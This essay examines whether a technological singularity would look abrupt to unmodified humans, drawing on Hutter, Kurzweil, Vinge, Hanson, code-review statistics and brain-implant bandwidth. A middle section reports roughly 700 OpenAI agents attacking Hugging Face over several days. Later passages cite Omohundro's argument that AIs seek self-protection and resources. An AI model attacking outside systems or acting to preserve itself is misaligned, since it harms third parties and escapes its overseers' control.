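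Playing a recording in slow motion helps outsiders only if speed is what keeps them from following it. Hutter thinks they could understand the slowed recording if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it, but he doubts that humans are that close. He also expects the outsiders' recording equipment to become inadequate eventually, leaving them only coarse statistics to monitor.

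### Reviewing code that machines write

The viewer also has to trust the summary, because there is no time to check it against the full record. Software companies already face this problem, since colleagues normally review each proposed change to shared code, called a pull request, before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

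The company roughly reached the target after ten months. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Automated reviewers did most of the extra work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

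These figures imply that human reviewers looked at about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed steady, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They can't rule out slower damage, because the reversal rate doesn't measure undiscovered defects or code that has become harder to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI.

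*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers similar evidence from the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The rate fell most clearly for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. So AI use alone does not seem to stop people from checking code, but heavy automation may.

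Many code reviewers now also depend on summaries. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Like Hutter's viewer, these reviewers keep the full record and study only part of it. They can reconstruct any change later, but they approve more code without understanding it.

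### The tempo of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in an incident that shows how long it can take to notice and reconstruct such events. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack over six days.

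OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the breach of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to the breach on July 20, and disclosed it the next day. OpenAI and two research firms published detailed reports on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), 44 days after the breach ended. One person reading a message or file per minute for eight hours a day would have needed about 146 days to read them all.

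No event on this timeline required reactions faster than a person's. OpenAI took six days after the end of the breach to notice anything, acted within a day or two, and needed about five more weeks to publish a full account. If the agents had worked a hundred times faster and everything else had stayed the same, the three days of intrusion would have taken 43 minutes, but the investigation would have taken as long as it did.

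### Who counts as unmodified

The people in these examples relied on software as well as their own brains. Johnson and colleagues needed it to find the price movements they studied, and most of the code reviewers had asked an AI for help. Whether these people were unmodified observers depends on whether the tools a person uses count as part of their mind.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so its contents are among his beliefs and the notebook is part of his mind. They also cited research on the video game Tetris. Players can turn a falling shape on the screen in about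 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, but need about a second to turn it in their heads, so the button makes this step about three times faster without changing the brain.

If tools like these count as modifications, unmodified observers have been rare since writing spread, and Kurzweil's claim about how change will look to them would apply to almost nobody. If tools don't count, an unmodified person may use any summary, alarm or assistant machines can provide, and the pace they can follow will rise as the tools improve. Premise (3) would then need a limit on what people can do with the best available tools, which is much harder to establish than a limit on the brain.

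Clark and Chalmers counted a tool as part of the mind only under certain conditions. Otto always carries his notebook, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and he wrote down the information because he had already accepted it (they were less sure that this last condition was necessary). An AI's summary of something new fails the last condition, and people often don't trust it automatically either. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. Such a summary is more like a report from a well-informed colleague, whom few people would regard as part of their own mind.

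Other philosophers, notably Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, reject the argument even for Otto, because a thing can be connected to a mind without being part of it. We can test premise (3) without settling that dispute. We can call people unmodified if nobody has altered their brains, whatever tools they carry, and then ask how much those tools help them follow change. Tools help greatly with noticing and reconstructing events, and automatic rules such as trading pauses can respond on a person's behalf. Tools help least with understanding, because a person can take in even a good explanation only at the speed of reading or listening.

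### Brain implants and merger

Kurzweil expects people to solve this by connecting their brains directly to machines. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding the implant company Neuralink. In a remark that Zheng and Meister quote, Musk said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because communicating through their fingers is too slow.

Implants have so far been slower than the ordinary channels they are meant to improve on. The figures in the table come from Zheng and Meister, except for the mouse figure, which comes from *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

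| Channel | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Implant that decodes intended handwriting (2021) | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes intended speech (2023) | about 5 |
| Computer mouse | 4.8 to 6.4 |
| Typing | 10 |
| Speaking at a comfortable pace for listeners | 13 |

Brain-computer interfaces are improving. Neuralink said in 2024 that its first patient had reached 8 bits a second with a cursor. Paradromics (2026) claims more than 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, though it made the claim before its planned clinical study. The figure measures how quickly and accurately a computer can decode brain signals. Jiang distinguishes what a computer can decode from what the person means to say. A decoder may pick up a word that the user considered and rejected, so the user still has to choose and confirm. Adding electrodes may not make that step much faster.

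Zheng and Meister predict that an implant in a healthy brain would carry about 10 bits a second, no faster than talking by telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around this limit. Jiang is more cautious. All the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain, although nobody has found one.

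Following change also requires getting information into the brain. Cochlear implants already do this for hearing, but they deliver speech only as fast as it is spoken. Jiang doubts that an implant could install a physical skill such as playing the piano, because the skill depends on the player's hands and muscles and on correcting mistakes through practice. He leaves open whether an implant could transfer purely factual knowledge.

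Hutter argues that even if these obstacles disappeared and people merged with machines, the brain's capacity would still be bounded, so any explosive growth would take place in the artificial part, which would come to dominate and eventually make the biological brain superfluous. For example, if the artificial part began as the brain's equal and doubled every year, after ten years the brain would contribute less than a thousandth of the total. If the brain still had to approve every thought, the combined mind would have to wait for it; otherwise, only the artificial part would be keeping up with the change. Hutter therefore thinks that enhancement through such interfaces can work only for a time, before it breaks down or the person in effect becomes an insider.

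Kurzweil agrees that the non-biological part will come to dominate, but he regards the result as still human. The two men differ mainly over whether the original person survives the process. Even if Kurzweil is right, merging with machines would reduce the number of unmodified observers without helping those who remain keep up.

### A century of change in a decade

People who stay unmodified will also depend on governments, courts and companies to respond on their behalf. Sandberg (2018) observed that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change, so any difficulty comes from some things speeding up more than others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrated such a mismatch by asking readers to imagine that all the scientific and technological developments of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925, while people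 and institutions worked at their ordinary speed.

On that timetable, scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in May 1926, and the first atomic bombs would have fallen in January 1927. An American president who took office in March 1925 would have dealt with about four decades of inventions in one term and left the White House three months before the first moon landing. Diplomats spent about three years negotiating the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If they had needed as long in the compressed decade, about thirty years' worth of new technology would have arrived during the negotiations.

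If political events sped up as well, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American discussions, wrote that if the group had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

People in this imagined decade would easily have noticed the bomb and the moon landing, and could have understood them about as well as most people do now. Historians could have written about the decade afterwards. People would mainly have struggled to respond in time, especially when many of them had to agree.

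The thought experiment assumes that slow institutions would not have delayed the technology. This is doubtful for cars, medicines and computers, which needed roads, trials and customers, but more plausible for weapons that a government can build in secret. A tenfold acceleration would therefore strain people's ability to respond the most, mainly when a small group can deploy a technology without waiting for anyone else.

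## The same growth timed from outside and from inside

MacAskill and Moorhouse's imagined decade was hard for people because they had only ten years to deal with a century of inventions. Minds that thought and acted ten times as fast would have had the equivalent of a century to deal with the same inventions.

### Doublings on two clocks

The simplest case is the speed explosion that Chalmers quoted. Yudkowsky proposed it in November 1996 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, while arguing with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had objected that smarter beings might take longer to make themselves smarter still if the task got harder quickly enough. Yudkowsky (1996) replied that faster computers would be enough, even without greater intelligence, because computing power would double every two "subjective" years once computers did the research.

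A subjective year is a year of inside time. Watson (1996), another member of the list, wanted to define it as the time a computer needs to do as much computation as a person does in a calendar year. Each doubling then takes two subjective years, so infinitely many would take forever in subjective time, even though they all fit into four calendar years.

In practice, improvements would arrive gradually and not in sudden doublings. If τ is inside time in years, the machines' speed relative to a person is

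s = 2^(τ/2)

This is an ordinary exponential. But the inside clock runs s times as fast as the calendar, so dτ/dt = s, and the speed at calendar time t is

s = 1/(1 − t/T), where T = 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years

This is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1, which becomes infinite at T. T is less than four years because the machines benefit from each improvement immediately rather than after a full doubling. The same process therefore reaches a singularity on a definite calendar date but never reaches one by the inside clock.

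The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed an equivalent model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. While people produce knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially in calendar time, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Once computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed grows hyperbolically.

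In this model, the speed doubles every two years that the researchers experience, whether they are humans or the machines that later take over. In calendar time, the growth rate starts to climb when the machines take over. So Kurzweil's smooth trend and Yudkowsky's upward break could both correctly describe one process, though neither of them puts it that way. But Kurzweil's charts use calendar years, so the break would show on them.

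Hanson (1996) replied to Yudkowsky the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the assumption of a doubling every two subjective years needed a more detailed argument. The second point is more damaging. If each doubling took twice as much inside time as the last (2, 4, then 8 years), each would take two calendar years, and outsiders would see Moore's law continue as usual. If the inside time grew by only half with each doubling, the calendar intervals would still shrink by a quarter each time, and the singular date would be eight years away instead of four. The date disappears only if the inside time per doubling grows at least as fast as the speed.

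Chip research seems to have been well below that threshold. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about twenty doublings, that is an increase of roughly 15% per doubling, which would move the singular date from four years to a little under five. But adding researchers who work in parallel is not quite the same as adding years of inside time, and the count leaves out the time needed to build factories.

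Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the series as a forecast. He told the same list that it illustrated positive feedback but was not a plausible scenario, since nothing justified extending the doubling time forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities (Yudkowsky 1998). He still thought it established a minimum, because the pace of human progress is no longer a guide once machines can influence the speed of research, a conclusion that requires much less than an infinite series.

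### A million-fold limit

Another contributor, Porter (1997), asked how much subjective time would pass before the machines reached a physical ceiling. He took the ceiling to be a millionfold gain, a figure he attributed to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. A million is about 2²⁰, so the machines would need twenty doublings, which take forty subjective years at two years each. Porter's calendar total was about two years because he assumed that the first doubling takes one year. If it takes two years, as in Yudkowsky's version, the total is two minutes short of four years, and the last doubling takes about two minutes.

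In the continuous version, the process runs as follows.

| Calendar time left before the singular date | Speed relative to a person | Inside time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 years | 1 | 0 |
| 1 year | 2.9 | 3 years |
| 1 month | 35 | 10 years |
| 1 day | 1,050 | 20 years |
| 1 hour | 25,000 | 29 years |
| 91 seconds | 1,000,000 (the limit) | 40 years |

Every value in this table is finite, and the machines stay at the limit once the singular date arrives. Even so, a statistician who measured their speed once a year would record 1, 1.5, 3.3 and then 1,000,000. If someone went to sleep eight hours before the singular date, the machines would be about 3,200 times as fast as a person at bedtime and at the limit by morning. Nearly twenty years would have passed for the machines overnight.

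The insiders' forty years would be far less dramatic. Their computers would become a million times faster by doubling in speed every two years, about the rate people saw between 1965 and 2005. Those years brought large changes, but few people who worked through them describe them as a rupture in history.

A much higher ceiling on computing speed would add little time to the series. Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer is about 115 doublings above the higher estimate of the brain's computing rate. Insiders would reach it in about 230 years of their own time, and the calendar total would still be just under four years. Signal delays would end Yudkowsky's series well before that, so the physically possible part of the progress that "goes to infinity" in four years would contain less than 230 years of history for insiders.

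### Hutter's insiders and outsiders

Hutter examined what people inside and outside a virtual society of minds running on computers would notice. He argued that the experience of those inside would depend on where the extra computing power went.

| Where the extra computing power goes | What insiders notice | What outsiders notice |
|---|---|---|
| Minds and their virtual world speed up together | Nothing, except that the outside world slows | Activity too fast to follow |
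| More minds join at the same speed | A larger society in which nobody thinks faster | More inventions per year |
| Minds speed up but their surroundings don't | Slow surroundings, with more time to think about each observation | Better decisions in the same calendar time |

If insiders' thoughts and surroundings speed up equally, their lives go on as before. Someone had already pointed out on the Extropians list that if everyone thinks and lives ten times as fast, progress is ten times faster by the clock but no faster in subjective time. Hutter adds that insiders who could see the outside world would see it slow down. If their speed grew hyperbolically all the way to the date when it becomes infinite, they would live through an infinite future in a finite amount of calendar time, and the outside world would seem to come to a halt.

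The second case shows that inside time can mean either the amount of work done or the time each mind lives through. A thousand minds working side by side at human speed do a thousand years of work in one calendar year, but none of them lives through more than a year. It is also unclear whether a faster mind would feel more time pass. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, notes that a minute can feel much longer or shorter than it is, and argues that no known account of felt duration makes it plausible that felt duration in itself affects a person's welfare. The amount of work done is enough to calculate the doublings, but not to support claims about what insiders live through.

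Hutter's first case also has a weakness, because the insiders would still depend on physical factories for their computers. If a new batch of chips took one day to arrive, minds running a million times faster than people would wait 2,700 inside years for it. They would also notice delays within their own network. A light signal takes about 19 milliseconds to travel from London to New York, which would be five hours to them. Insiders would therefore have plenty of evidence that they were accelerating, because everything physical would seem to become extremely slow.

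Hutter thinks outsiders would no longer connect the process with intelligence once they could monitor only coarse statistics, such as how much heat the computers gave off. They might regard it as a curious physical phenomenon, like a black hole watched from a safe distance. He argues that compressed messages look like noise, and also suggests that a society could produce so much information that the total becomes worthless, just as readers would learn nothing from a library that contains every possible book.

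Those arguments apply to communication among insiders, not to what they send out. Hutter accepts that insiders might choose to pass information to people at a rate people can absorb. A chip design has to be legible to the factory that makes the chip, even if outsiders can't follow the designers' conversations.

### Inward and outward explosions

How much an outsider needs to understand also depends on whether computing grows by using matter more efficiently or by using more of it. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into more and more efficient computers, until it reaches the best arrangement physics allows, known as "computronium". In an outward explosion, more and more matter turns into computers of fixed efficiency. Computing now grows in both ways, since people build more computers as well as faster ones.

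An inward explosion could happen in a sealed building, and the neighbors might never know. An outward explosion would compete with outsiders for land, energy and materials. Hutter expects that outsiders could flee for a while, but that the expansion would eventually become too fast to escape, limited in theory only by the speed of light. It would then kill them or turn them into insiders.

This distinction may matter more than speed for Kurzweil's claim. An inward explosion best fits the idea of a rupture that exists only from a particular viewpoint, but outsiders would have the least reason to notice it. In an outward explosion, unmodified people would certainly notice a break, but anybody could measure it, in square kilometres or in lives.

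### Whether an unperceived explosion has happened

Hutter concludes that insiders may not experience an intelligence explosion and that outsiders may be unable to recognise one. He compares the question of whether one has happened to the old puzzle about a tree that falls in a forest when nobody hears it.

The speed explosion would be real even if no one perceived it. Suppose the insiders' computer contains a counter that advances once for each year's worth of human thinking. After Porter's twenty doublings, the counter would read forty, while only four calendar years would have passed. Both numbers are real, and the speed explosion consists in the relation between them. Anyone could compare them afterwards, including insiders and outsiders who had noticed nothing unusual at the time.

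Faster computing normally takes more power, so outsiders could detect an outward explosion from the electricity bill. They might miss an inward explosion, because efficiency could rise as fast as speed, and the computers would then give off the same heat while doing a million times the work. A more reliable test would be to set the insiders problems whose answers outsiders can check. Outsiders could run a proof through a checking program without understanding how it was discovered, or multiply the factors of a large number together without knowing how the insiders found them. If answers that once took a year arrived in half a minute, outsiders would know that something had sped up by a factor of a million. This test requires the insiders to cooperate, and it stops being informative once every answer comes back immediately.

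Intelligence is harder to measure because it has no agreed unit. Hutter illustrates the problem with a world that contains only chess. Perfect play is the most intelligent behaviour possible there, so it gets a score of 1. If a program's score equals t at time t, it rises steadily towards 1 without any explosion. If the same program is measured by 1/(1 − score), its value at time t is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, even though the program plays the same moves. Hutter considers the first scale more plausible, since a program at t + 0.001 is only slightly better than one at t.

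The infinity in this example comes from the vertical scale, whereas in Yudkowsky's series it comes from the clock. A count of operations has a natural zero and unit, so "a million times faster" has a definite meaning, but "a million times more intelligent" may mean nothing until someone specifies which tasks are being compared. Anyone who claims that machines have passed through an intelligence explosion should therefore say what the machines can now do that they couldn't do before. Outsiders could check many such claims even if they had missed the process.

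Hutter leaves open whether intelligence in the real world has a ceiling. His preferred formal measure has one, because a theoretical agent called AIXI scores higher than any other. But AIXI cannot be computed, and a tiny difference in score near the top might still decide which of two agents prevails. If humans are far from the ceiling, as he suspects, outsiders could experience something like an explosion even though the scale is finite.

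### Hanson's age of em

Hanson later described a world where the two clocks differ enormously and no curve has a singular date on either of them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumed that engineers will one day scan individual human brains and run working copies on computers. He calls these emulations "ems". A typical em runs about 1,000 times as fast as a person, and the full range extends from roughly a million times slower to a million times faster. The book's *Introduction* says that the whole era may last only a year or two by the calendar but will seem like millennia to its inhabitants. (At the typical speed, it would last one or two thousand years.)

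Hanson estimates that the em economy would double about every month. The present world economy takes about fifteen years to double, so outsiders would see growth 180 times as fast. But a typical em would experience a month as 83 years, so it would see its economy grow by less than 1% a year. Hanson concludes that the em world would seem more stable to its inhabitants than ours does to us. In a century of its own time, an em could train for a job and practise it while the economy doubled little more than once.

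Hanson argues that the economy in this scenario speeds up mostly because factories can produce new workers as quickly as they produce other equipment. Faster minds by themselves, he argues, should not raise growth much. His ems also keep roughly the same speed throughout, so growth is exponential on both the outside clock and the ems' own, and only the doubling time differs between them.

Some of Hanson's critics thought the em era would be over within hours, because ems would quickly invent a better kind of AI. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered a version of this argument in which a million outstanding researchers, each running at a million times human speed, do three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. He replied that such a team would cost as much to run as a trillion ordinary ems, and that research output rises more like the square root of the number of researchers.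 Even at the square-root rate, the team would finish in about eight hours, so his argument depends more on the cost and on his view that most innovation comes from outside formal research.

The same post assumed that conventional AI would need centuries to reach human level, so ems would come first. Progress in language models since then has made that order look unlikely, and a reader commented that the post had "aged badly". But the arithmetic of the two clocks would apply just as well to other fast minds.

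Econlib (2016) complained that biological humans take up about 2% of the book, when a writer truly undecided about whether ems are people would have given them about half. Hanson expects humans to live in comfortable retirement far from the em cities, supported by their investments. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), he said the transition might take as little as five years once it began, so people should secure assets or insurance beforehand.

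These retired humans would face a risk that the ems would hardly notice. Hanson writes that human lifespans would depend mainly on the stability of em civilisation. Suppose that civilisation has a 1% chance of catastrophic collapse in each century of em time. An em with a century-long career might reasonably ignore that risk. But twenty em centuries would pass in two calendar years, so a human would face about an 18% chance of a collapse in that time. In this respect the em era would be far more turbulent for humans, although the events and their causes would be the same for everyone.

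Some ems would think more slowly than humans and so would see the growth from outside. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) reports Hanson's estimate that the slowest ems would run at about a ten-billionth of human speed, because below some point slowing down saves little money. At that speed, the time since the beginning of the universe would feel like about a year, and a two-year em era would last six thousandths of a second. Even recorded human history would pass too fast for such an em to follow. The change therefore looks abrupt because of the difference in speed, and a mind on a computer can be a more extreme outsider than any human.

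### Two kinds of singularity in a black hole

Physicists have long asked whether an infinity belongs to the world or to the way someone describes it. All lines of longitude meet at the North Pole, so the pole has no definite longitude, but an explorer who walks across it notices nothing unusual. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity. It comes from the grid used to map the Earth, and a different grid removes it.

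A black hole has one of each kind. If a distant observer uses the most natural coordinates, the equations for the space around the hole contain the term

1/(1 − R/r)

where r measures distance from the centre and R is the radius of the event horizon. The term becomes infinite at r = R, just as the machines' speed 1/(1 − t/T) does at t = T. In the 1930s the physicist Georges Lemaître showed that the infinity at the horizon comes from the choice of coordinates. An astronaut who fell into a large enough black hole would cross the horizon without noticing anything special there. At the centre, by contrast, the curvature of space-time becomes infinite in any coordinates, and the astronaut would get there quickly. In the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the fall from the horizon would take about a minute at most. Many physicists suspect that the infinity at the centre shows where general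 relativity fails, but no change of coordinates can remove it.

Kurzweil used a black hole's event horizon as an image of what people cannot know in advance. Hutter points out that the time effect in a speed explosion runs in the opposite direction from the one at a black hole. An astronaut falling into a black hole reaches the centre in a finite time by their own watch, while a distant observer sees them slow down and never quite cross the horizon. In an unlimited speed explosion, outsiders reach the singular date in a finite time by their own calendar, while insiders never reach it. If the two cases worked the same way, physics would support Kurzweil's claim well, since the rupture would exist in the outsider's description and disappear from the insider's.

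That reversal makes it doubtful that a speed explosion contains a coordinate singularity. New coordinates at a black hole's horizon let us follow the astronaut to the other side. The inside clock only stretches the time before the singular date until it lasts forever, so it never takes the insiders past that date, and the machines' speed still passes every finite level. Hutter doesn't say this, but the same change of clock would work on the 1960 population forecast. If growth is hyperbolic with ε equal to 1 (the fitted value was 1.01), and we count time in years of life lived by everyone together, population grows exponentially and never becomes infinite, though people would still have needed food every calendar day.

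Inside time also differs from an astronaut's time. The astronaut's watch, heartbeat and atomic clock all agree, so the astronaut's time is as physically valid as anyone else's. Inside time measures the work the insiders do, while their hardware ages in calendar time. An atomic clock next to their computer would also keep calendar time, and the insiders would see it slow down as they sped up. Hutter allows for this when he says that a uniform speed-up has no effect provided that no external clock measures absolute time, but insiders would have many such clocks.

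An explosion of unlimited speed would therefore resemble the centre of a black hole more than its horizon, because the speed would grow without bound on both clocks. An actual explosion would have a limit, so its speed would stay finite on both clocks and neither comparison would hold. The outsider would still record a near-vertical rise in calendar time, and nothing in the physics of black holes would make that rise an illusion.

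Vinge used the analogy more loosely. In his conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he wrote that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there has to become infinite. Porter's capped series has such a place, where the machines reach their limit. For forty years the insiders have seen computers double in speed every two years, and then the improvement stops. If the ceiling arrived that suddenly, the curve would have a corner by either clock. The outsiders would see the end of an extraordinary burst, while the insiders, who had noticed nothing unusual about the pace until then, might regard the end of progress as the real break in their history.

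## Whether the singularity is a limit on prediction

Vinge mainly worried that people would lose the regularity that lets them forecast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he suggested that science-fiction writers had noticed the loss first. They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge later explained that he had taken the word "singularity" from general relativity, where it means a place where a smooth, simple model fails and physicists need a more complicated one.

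That comparison supports less than the image of a wall suggests. When a theory fails at the centre of a black hole, physicists look for a better theory. By analogy, superhuman minds would defeat our present ways of forecasting, but some other way might still work. To get a wall, Vinge needs an argument about minds:

1. To forecast what a mind will do, a forecaster must be at least as intelligent as that mind.
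2. Minds more intelligent than any human will decide the course of events.
3. So no human can forecast the course of events.

The usual argument for the first premise comes from chess. Yudkowsky's 2007 summary of the Event Horizon school pointed out that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves.

Even if the argument works, it concerns only what people can know beforehand. A failed forecast stops mattering once the date arrives and everyone can see what happened. Unmodified humans would be permanently cut off only if they also couldn't understand events afterwards.

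### The 1998 discussion

The most thorough examination of Vinge's thesis took place in 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson reports that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians list. Vinge wrote that earlier critics had mostly doubted that machines could ever equal human minds. The 1998 commenters objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

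Vinge compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, not because they are too low on a single scale of intelligence. He argued that people can grasp the general nature of minds more capable than their own because they have a general language and several sciences of the mind, and that a group can often manage a system too complicated for one person. He thought the future would become gradually harder to predict the further ahead people looked, as it always has, with no point at which prediction abruptly fails.

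The programmer Hal Finney gave another answer to the animal comparison (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He argued that insects probably don't understand anything, so it makes little sense to say they fail to understand us. It is fairer to ask whether their simple models of the world work on people, and they often do. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom would catch them. Ants and cockroaches live in our houses. Finney concluded that we might be like ants to superhuman minds and still predict some of what those minds do.

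This is a good reply to the claim that we could predict nothing, but it is not very reassuring. In the online chat *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002), the host, editor Gardner Dozois, remarked that people are usually indifferent to ants unless they want to build a bypass where the nest is. An ant could correctly predict how people behave on ordinary days and still fail to predict the bypass.

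Bostrom objected that unpredictability is a very strong claim, since it means we can know nothing about the later world. If we believed it, we would have no reason to try to steer events, because we couldn't anticipate the effects of our actions. Sandberg had complained that talk of an unpredictable future ends inquiry the way "It is the Will of God" does. The writer Damien Broderick, who quoted Sandberg, thought Vinge meant only a barrier to *confident* anticipation, and wanted people to start thinking hard about what lay beyond it. These complaints are about the effects of believing the thesis, which could be discouraging and still true. They are awkward for Vinge mainly because he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds himself.

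The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" means. A useful forecast only has to rate some futures as more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Nielsen thought physics and mathematics could already rule some futures out. Signals faster than light are very probably impossible. In 1982, physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only equations known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that certain problems have no efficient solution on ordinary or quantum computers.

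Nielsen also doubted the second premise. He argued that very intelligent beings might not want to control everything ("Feynman never ran for President"), and that humans and bacteria share the Earth though neither clearly dominates. The philosopher Max More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity" because he expected superhuman minds to depend on slower people and companies to get anything done.

In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and agreed with Nielsen that some clearly stated goals are unattainable. He reduced his thesis to two points, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but increasingly found a milder picture plausible. The part of a superhuman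 mind that makes decisions might be no deeper than a person, but have far better intuition because of the vast processing beneath it. He thought this kind of mind fairly easy to imagine, because people already depend on unconscious processing.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted the weaker wording and said the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine after a billion years of technical progress. Vinge expected the same change within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson thought Vinge had offered little analysis to support this. When Vinge then wrote that his thesis left the form of the later world entirely open, Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes would come once superhuman minds existed.

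This is slightly unfair, because "less understandable" is still a description of those changes. But it is a claim about understanding them, not forecasting them.

### Predicting the result without the moves

The chess example that supports the first premise also shows what is wrong with it. Chess players have ratings based on their past results, and the standard formula gives the stronger player's expected score in a game as

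1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in rating, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. Someone who barely knows how the pieces move can do this calculation.

Yudkowsky developed this point in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose I assign a probability to each move Kasparov might make next, and another player chooses moves at random with those same probabilities. I know no more about Kasparov's next move than about the random player's. But I expect Kasparov to win and the random player to lose, because I know Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it. The first premise is therefore true of exact moves but false of outcomes.

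This was a change of emphasis for Yudkowsky, who in 1998 had listed unknowability among the features of his own concept of the singularity. When he asked himself what life would be like afterwards, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

Predicting outcomes in this way requires knowing the other side's goal, which is easy in chess. Bostrom suggested in his 1998 comment that superhuman machines would have the values their creators gave them. Only a few sets of values might then be plausible, each leading towards the state of the world that best satisfies it. He acknowledged that this assumes the creators make no serious mistake. In his later work, Bostrom regarded such mistakes as the main danger, as many AI researchers now do.

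We can make some predictions about an AI system without knowing its goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources, since both help with most projects. Economics and selection may also help us predict what happens when many minds compete. Hanson predicted in *The Age of Em* that wages for emulated workers would fall to about what it costs to run them. As long as a copied worker earns more than it costs, somebody will profit from making another copy, and the extra workers push wages down. We can follow this reasoning without being as clever as the workers, though it would fail if a government or a single dominant mind restricted copying.

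I think this is the most serious objection to Vinge's strong claim, and it defeats the idea that nothing is predictable. But the predictions we can still make are very general. Even if we know that a superhuman mind will gather resources, we may not know whether it will take the land we live on, which is what we would most like to know. That may be a detail of its plan, as hard to predict as a single move in a chess game.

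### Walls, surges and horizons

*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002) discusses whether the singularity is a "wall" or a "surge". A wall is a point beyond which people can no longer say anything useful about what comes next. A surge is very fast but never infinite change that takes people through a historically brief transition to a posthuman condition. More and Kurzweil both expected a surge, and Kurzweil argued that a wall would require infinite change.

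That argument works against a mathematical limit on prediction, but not against Vinge's limit, which comes from minds that outthink the forecaster. One sudden jump in intelligence would be enough to produce Vinge's limit.

More also distinguished a wall at a fixed date from a horizon that moves. As progress accelerates, people can see fewer years ahead, but the last year they can see still gets later. We can calculate this using Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade, if we assume that a forecaster can always foresee the next twenty years' worth of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000.

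| Forecaster's present | How far ahead the forecaster can see | Last year in view |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12.5 years | 2012 |
| 2020 | 4.3 years | 2024 |
| 2040 | 14 months | 2041 |
| 2100 | 7 days | 2100 |

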